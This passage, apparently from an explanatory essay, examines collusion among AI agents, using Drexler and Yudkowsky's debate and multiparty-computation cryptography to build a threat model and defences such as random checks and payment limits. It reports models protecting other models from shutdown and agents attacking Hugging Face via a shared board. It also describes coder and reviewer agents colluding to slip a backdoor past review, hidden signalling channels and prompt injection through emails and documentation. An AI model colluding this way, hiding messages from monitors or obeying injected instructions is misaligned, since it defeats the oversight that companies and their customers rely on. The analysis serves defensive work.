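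Drexler and Yudkowsky still disagree on at least two points. Drexler thinks people can get very capable answers from systems with no goals beyond answering the question they are given, while Yudkowsky expects very capable systems to pursue goals of their own. The two also disagree about how well AI systems could verify one another's commitments through the limited channels people leave open, and Drexler's systems might not even know which critics they would face.

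In a reply to Drexler's 2022 essay, Yudkowsky accepted that relatively weak AI systems might fail to cooperate with one another, but asked how people could use them to protect the world from stronger ones a few months later. Drexler answered that they could help with engineering, planning and security tests, and so strengthen the world's defences before the stronger systems arrived. Yudkowsky also objected that AIs assigned to catch one another lying have to think about minds and deception, the subjects he would most like a dangerous AI to know nothing about. This is a serious drawback, because the knowledge that makes an AI a good critic would also make it better at conspiring.

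Later evidence gives both Yudkowsky and Drexler some support. The tests in which models protected other developers' models from shutdown weaken the case for relying on diversity, since they show that systems from different companies can share an inclination nobody intended. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly copies of one model with similar tasks and a shared message board, and Drexler would expect collusion under those conditions. Neither case tested an arrangement like the one he proposes. Neither involved AIs that could verify one another's code, so Yudkowsky's argument about superintelligences also remains untested.

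In his 2025 essay, Drexler describes a division of labour in which AI systems propose plans, people choose among them with advice from competing AIs, and other systems carry out and monitor the work in small steps. He considers this arrangement practical and often attractive for other reasons. But businesses want agents that remember past work, share notes and run for days without supervision, and those features help agents collude. A company that wants the protection Drexler describes may have to give up some of those features.

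### Can the conflict survive a better deal?

A defender can test a conflict by comparing the adversaries' total gain if they cooperate with their total gain if they don't. If cooperating yields more and they can make a binding deal, some way of dividing the proceeds leaves all of them better off. The poachers would gain $24,000 together and $20,000 apart. The clouds would gain $200 by cheating quietly and $40 by working honestly. In both cases, the conflict lasts only while something prevents the adversaries from reaching or enforcing a better deal.

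Adversaries can also make a deal without money. Suppose again that the coder gets credit for updates and the reviewer for finding flaws. The coder could put an obvious mistake in every update for the reviewer to report and the coder to fix. Both would get more credit, and the reviewer would seem to the company to be working well while it let a backdoor through. The sacrificial cartel protects a valuable product in much the same way.

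The third party can remove the clouds' joint gain by checking some tasks at random, even when the answers match. If it checks a share q of the tasks, two clouds that always cheat expect 200(1 − q) − 800q dollars per task, or 200 − 1,000q. When q is above 16 percent, that is less than the $40 they would earn honestly. The calculation doesn't depend on distrust between the clouds, so it holds even if one company owns both.

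Random checks might make the second cloud unnecessary. A single cloud that always cheats earns 100(1 − q) − 400q on average, which falls below the $20 it would earn honestly once q passes the same 16 percent. The client would pay $100 for the work and about $40 on average for the checks, compared with $200 for two clouds. The second cloud can still reveal an accidental error in any task, while the third party would check only about 16 percent of them. But a client considering paying for a conflict should first find out what it would cost to check the work directly.

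The defender also has to plan for the adversaries making peace without its knowledge. If the client relies only on Dong and colleagues' contracts, it then accepts a wrong answer without warning, but if it also makes random checks, it would probably discover the collusion after a few tasks. The company could similarly limit what the bookkeeper can pay out in a day and have a person examine a random sample of the updates the reviewer has approved. It could also plant flaws to see whether the reviewer reports them, but a reviewer colluding with the coder could report the planted flaws and still approve the coder's, so the sample has to include the coder's real updates.

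## How can a threat model describe partial and shifting alliances?

A company can plan for some of its adversaries to cooperate without assuming that all of them will. It might think that the coder and the reviewer could collude and that the hacker could trick the bookkeeper, but that a plot among all four is far-fetched. Neither a single merged attacker nor four separate adversaries fits that belief. Cryptographers have developed several models between these two extremes.

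### Listing the possible coalitions

The most direct description is an adversary structure, a list of every coalition the system has to withstand. *Multiparty computation unconditionally secure against Q^2 adversary structures* (Smith and Stiglic, 1998) also requires the list to include every smaller group within a listed coalition, since a system that is safe against two parties together should be safe against either one. The familiar assumption that up to t participants may be corrupt is a special case in which the list contains every group of t or fewer.

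Suppose four banks want to find out whether a customer has defaulted on all of them, without learning anything else. Banks 1, 2 and 3 are in the same city, and bank 4 is abroad. The planners think any two of the local banks might collude, but that a plot among all three would be exposed. They expect bank 4 to act alone if it cheats. The largest coalitions they plan for are therefore {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {4}.

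*General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-party Computation*, by Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer, restates a condition that Hirt and Maurer proved in 1997. A group can compute every function safely against the semi-honest coalitions on such a list if and only if no two of those coalitions together include every member. The banks' list meets this condition. For example, {1, 2} and {1, 3} leave out bank 4, and {1, 2} and {4} leave out bank 3. A rule that let any two banks collude would fail, because {1, 2} and {3, 4} include all four. A rule that allowed only one corrupt bank would pass, but it would leave out the pairs that the planners are worried about.

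To see why the protocol can't be secure if the listed groups cover everyone, suppose {1, 2} and {3, 4} are both on the list. If each pair pools its records, the protocol becomes a conversation between two parties, X and Y, who want to know only whether both would answer yes. If either party's answer is no, the messages can't depend on the other's answer, or the first party would learn it. So any given exchange of messages is equally likely whether the answers are no-no, no-yes or yes-no.

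The probability of an exchange is the product of two factors, one that depends only on X's answer and one only on Y's. Changing X's answer from no to yes leaves the product the same when Y's answer is no, so X's factor must be the same for both answers. The same goes for Y's factor. Each exchange is therefore as likely when both answers are yes as in the other cases, so nobody can tell from the messages that the customer has defaulted on all the banks.

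This limit applies to attackers with unlimited computing power. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the four banks could withstand any three semi-honest colluders, according to results summarised in *MPC vs. SFE* by Beerliová-Trubíniová, Fitzi and colleagues. The list gives the banks secrecy that survives even if somebody breaks the encryption.

Coalitions that may also break the rules are harder to withstand. Perfect security requires that no three of them together include every member of the group, and the banks don't meet this condition because {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {4} together include all four. The banks can still withstand these coalitions if they accept a tiny chance of error and have a broadcast channel, which guarantees that everyone receives the same message.

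A list can also get very long. Hirt and Tschudi, in *Efficient General-Adversary Multi-Party Computation*, expect a list for 25 participants to contain about a million coalitions. The best earlier protocols that tolerated every workable list of malicious coalitions needed communication proportional to the cube of the list's length. Hirt and Tschudi reduced this to the square for perfect security, and to the length itself if a tiny chance of error is acceptable. For a million coalitions, this reduces the factor from 10^18 to 10^12 or 10^6, respectively. Protocols that only limit the number of corrupt participants avoid this factor, so a list is most useful for a small group whose members differ a lot.

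Each coalition on the list is still a small merged attacker, so a list that includes A and C would miss the leak in the board's vote, where A exposed B's secret to C, who wasn't part of the attack. The list also describes only one coalition at a time. If banks 1 and 2 collude while bank 4 snoops separately, their secrets are safe as long as everyone follows the protocol and the two sides never share what they learn. The guarantee doesn't cover both sides breaking the protocol at once.

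### Coalitions with different powers

A hacker might control the bookkeeper but only read the coder's notes. Fitzi and colleagues call such an attacker a mixed adversary. Each entry on the list then has two parts, the parties the attacker controls and the parties whose records it can only read.

The extra detail can make a stronger guarantee possible. With three participants, earlier protocols could withstand an attacker with unlimited computing power only if it read one participant's records and controlled nobody. Fitzi and colleagues showed that a protocol can also withstand an attacker that takes full control of the second or third participant, as long as it can only read the first participant's records.

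Beerliová-Trubíniová and colleagues add the power to crash a participant. In their example, an attacker facing four participants can do one of three things:

- read the records of participant 1
- control participant 2 and crash participant 4
- control participant 3 and crash participant 4

For a single computation, everyone can send their inputs to participant 4, whose records the attacker can never read. Participant 4 works out the result and sends it to participant 1 first. If participant 4 crashes, the others know they are facing an alliance that can't read participant 1's records, so participant 1 can safely take over.

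This doesn't work for a computation that has to remember things between rounds, such as a stock market. If participant 4 crashes while holding a figure that participant 1 has never seen, participant 1 must rely on participants 2 and 3. One of them may be lying, and participant 1 can't always tell which. Beerliová-Trubíniová and colleagues show that no protocol can perfectly protect every such computation against this attacker. AI agents that work for days and keep notes are more like the stock market than a one-off computation.

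### Limiting what adversaries can tell each other

In an adversary structure, each pair of parties shares either everything or nothing. A defender may instead want to limit how much the parties can communicate.

In *Collusion-Free Protocols*, Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005) imagine poker players who are each in a cage that blocks every signal except their conversation with a trusted dealer. A protocol that replaces the dealer is collusion-free if it gives cheating players no more ways to communicate during the game than they had in the cages. The cheaters can still agree on a plan beforehand and share information afterwards.

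Ordinary protocols fail this test because they involve random choices, and a cheater can hide a message in a choice that looks random. The paper compares this to a photographer who sends a secret 0 or 1 by choosing a portrait in which the thirtieth hair from the left is white or dark. If the sender has enough freedom, nobody can detect the hidden message. The randomness can't simply be removed, because secure protocols need it.

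Lepinski and colleagues avoided this by making all the random choices before the deal, when the players have no information about their hands to pass on. After that, each move in the game has only one acceptable message. The method needs physical sealed envelopes, and players can still signal by coughing or by timing their messages. Whether it works also depends on the rules of the game. It works for poker if everyone sees which cards a player exchanges, but no method works if the other players see only how many cards were exchanged.

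*Collusion-Preserving Computation*, by Alwen, Katz and colleagues, notes that no collusion-free protocol exists for any non-trivial task when private channels connect each pair of participants. Two cheating participants can use their private channel to tell each other whatever they like. *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model*, by Katz and Lindell (2008), describes a solution in which every message passes through a mediator.

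Real adversaries often have some other way to communicate, so Alwen and colleagues define a stronger goal, called collusion preservation. If the adversaries can already exchange c bits, the protocol must not let them exchange more, apart from what the task itself allows.

They use a small counterexample to show that collusion-free protocols can fall short of this. In the example, the mediator of a collusion-free protocol also lets one participant leave a 2k-bit message, and gives that participant a random k-bit password. Anyone who presents the password receives the message. Participants with no other channel would have to guess the password, with a 1 in 2^k chance of success, so the protocol remains collusion-free. But two cheats with an outside channel of k bits can send the password over it, and so exchange 2k bits.

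A shared file store with secret links does the same thing on a larger scale. Suppose the company replaces its reviewer's free-text comments with a form that accepts only "approve" or "reject" and one line number out of 1,000. Each form can carry at most about 11 bits, but 12 forms can carry a 128-bit link to a file of any length, so the company would have to close the file store too. It would still have trouble limiting messages from the coder, which has to send code and can write the same function in many acceptable ways.

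Alwen and colleagues also built a general protocol that meets their stronger goal. Its mediator runs the whole computation internally, so participants see only their own inputs and results. The mediator also hides which stage the computation has reached, except for the timing of the results, because this knowledge could help adversaries coordinate. The working data is split between the mediator and the participants, so the mediator cannot read or alter it alone.

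A dishonest mediator can pass messages between the adversaries, so the protocol no longer limits their collusion. It still keeps inputs secret and results correct, as a standard protocol would against a merged attacker, although the adversaries can stop the computation before it produces a result. The company could build something similar by routing all its agents' messages through a simple program, as long as its other protections don't depend on that program.

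### Alliances that change over time

An adversary structure can easily describe an attacker that picks its victims as it goes. Fitzi and colleagues say their proofs extend to such attackers if the parties corrupted at any moment form a coalition on the structure's list.

Separate adversaries who change partners are harder to describe. Suppose banks 1 and 2 collude in spring and then fall out, and bank 1 joins bank 3 in autumn. No more than two banks ever collude at once, but bank 1 has now seen the records of all three local banks. The relevant coalition for secrecy is therefore {1, 2, 3}, which isn't on the list, while the one for joint action is still {1, 3} because bank 2 no longer cooperates. A threat model needs to record who can act together at the same time and, separately, whose knowledge could have been combined.

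How much knowledge carries over depends partly on what the parties have deleted. Canetti, Feige and colleagues (1996) point out in *Adaptively Secure Multi-party Computation* that an attacker gains much less from taking over a party that has really erased its old records.

Some secrets can also be refreshed. Suppose three parties hold 5, 9 and 3 as shares of the secret number 17. They add 4, −6 and 2 to their shares, which become 9, 3 and 5 and still total 17. Someone who copied the first two shares before the change and the third afterwards gets 19 instead. Real schemes choose the numbers so that two shares reveal nothing about the total. The company can similarly change passwords and account numbers after an agent might have seen them, but it can't change a customer's medical history.

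### A threat model for the company

The company can apply these ideas without the cryptography. It starts by writing down what each party can do, what it might want and how it could reach the others.

| Party | What it can do | What it might want | How it can reach the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | Change the software | Credit for updates, or to avoid replacement | Code, comments, shared log |
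| Reviewer | Approve changes | Credit for finding flaws, or to avoid replacement | Review forms, shared log |
| Bookkeeper | Send money | Balanced books | Shared log, payment notes |
| Hacker | Write emails, probe the website | Money | Emails that the bookkeeper reads |

The coder and the reviewer belong on the list of coalitions because they share a channel and may share a goal. The hacker and the bookkeeper belong there too, because a malicious email could give the bookkeeper instructions. The company should also include a case of open conflict, in which the coder tries to disable the reviewer so that the coder's updates go through.

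Here are the two defences from the start, isolation and cross-checking, with invented losses for the additional cases.

| Case | Loss with isolation | Loss with cross-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody colludes | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Hacker directs the bookkeeper | $450,000 | $200,000 |
| Coder sabotages the reviewer | $400,000 | $300,000 |
| Coder and reviewer collude | $450,000 | $700,000 |
| Merged attacker controls all four | $600,000 | $1,000,000 |

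Cross-checking is better in the first three cases and worse in the last two, where the coder and the reviewer are on the same side. The company therefore mainly needs to know how likely these two are to collude, which it can test and do something about. It doesn't need to know how likely its adversaries are to collude in general.

Suppose a person checks a sample of the updates that the reviewer has approved. If this costs $20,000 and cuts the loss from a colluding coder and reviewer to $400,000, cross-checking becomes better than isolation in every case except that of the merged attacker, even if the checks have no other benefit. A company that used only the last row would still choose isolation.

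The company should then record which separation each defence depends on, because otherwise nobody will notice when a change elsewhere removes it.

| Defence | Separation it depends on | What remains if that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer approves every update | The coder can neither win over nor disable the reviewer | A person's check of a sample |
| The bookkeeper pays only known suppliers | The hacker can't instruct the bookkeeper | The bank's daily payment limit |
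| Account numbers stay out of the shared log | The bookkeeper doesn't pass them on | New account numbers |
| The bank limits daily payments | None among the four, since only the owner can raise the limit | Nothing, so the owner's login needs its own protection |

Some of these changes will happen without any decision by the company. The bookkeeper's supplier might switch to the model that the coder and reviewer run on, or an upgrade might give all three agents a shared memory. Either would be a reason to go through the list again.

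### If the list omits the coalition that matters

One objection is that a defender will list only the alliances that are easy to imagine. The company's list, for example, leaves out an alliance between the hacker and the reviewer, who seem to have no contact. But the coder may install software from the internet, and the hacker can hide instructions in the software's documentation, which the reviewer then reads. Similarly, OpenAI intended to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but they met on a message board.

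A mistake of this kind can be worse with a list than with a simple limit on numbers, because the list may have no room for another coalition. The four banks can't add any coalition to theirs, because it would cover all four banks when combined with one already listed. For example, {1, 4} would do so with {2, 3}, and {1, 2, 3} would do so with {4}. Their perfect secrecy depends on having judged every possible alliance correctly.

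Threat modelers can protect themselves by keeping a weaker guarantee for the coalitions they have ruled out. *Best of Both Worlds*, by Acharya, Hazay and colleagues, takes up a problem that the cryptographer David Chaum posed in 1989. Several countries want to compare their lists of spies to find double agents. Each fears that most of the others might collude, but also that a few might break the encryption.

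Acharya and colleagues proved that one protocol can deal with both fears if and only if no two coalitions on the list together include all the participants. Listed coalitions learn nothing they shouldn't, even with unlimited computing power, and any other coalition would have to break the encryption to do so. The banks' list meets this condition, so if banks 1, 2 and 3 unexpectedly collude, bank 4's records are safe unless they break the encryption. The protocol also works against malicious coalitions if the participants accept that cheating participants can stop the computation before anyone gets a result.

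The company's equivalent is the bank's payment limit. If the limit is $20,000 a day and the owner reads the bank statement after every five days of payments, the four parties can send out at most $100,000 between readings, no matter which of them are working together. The payment limit doesn't protect the customer records, so the company would also need a similar limit on how many records anyone can download in a day.
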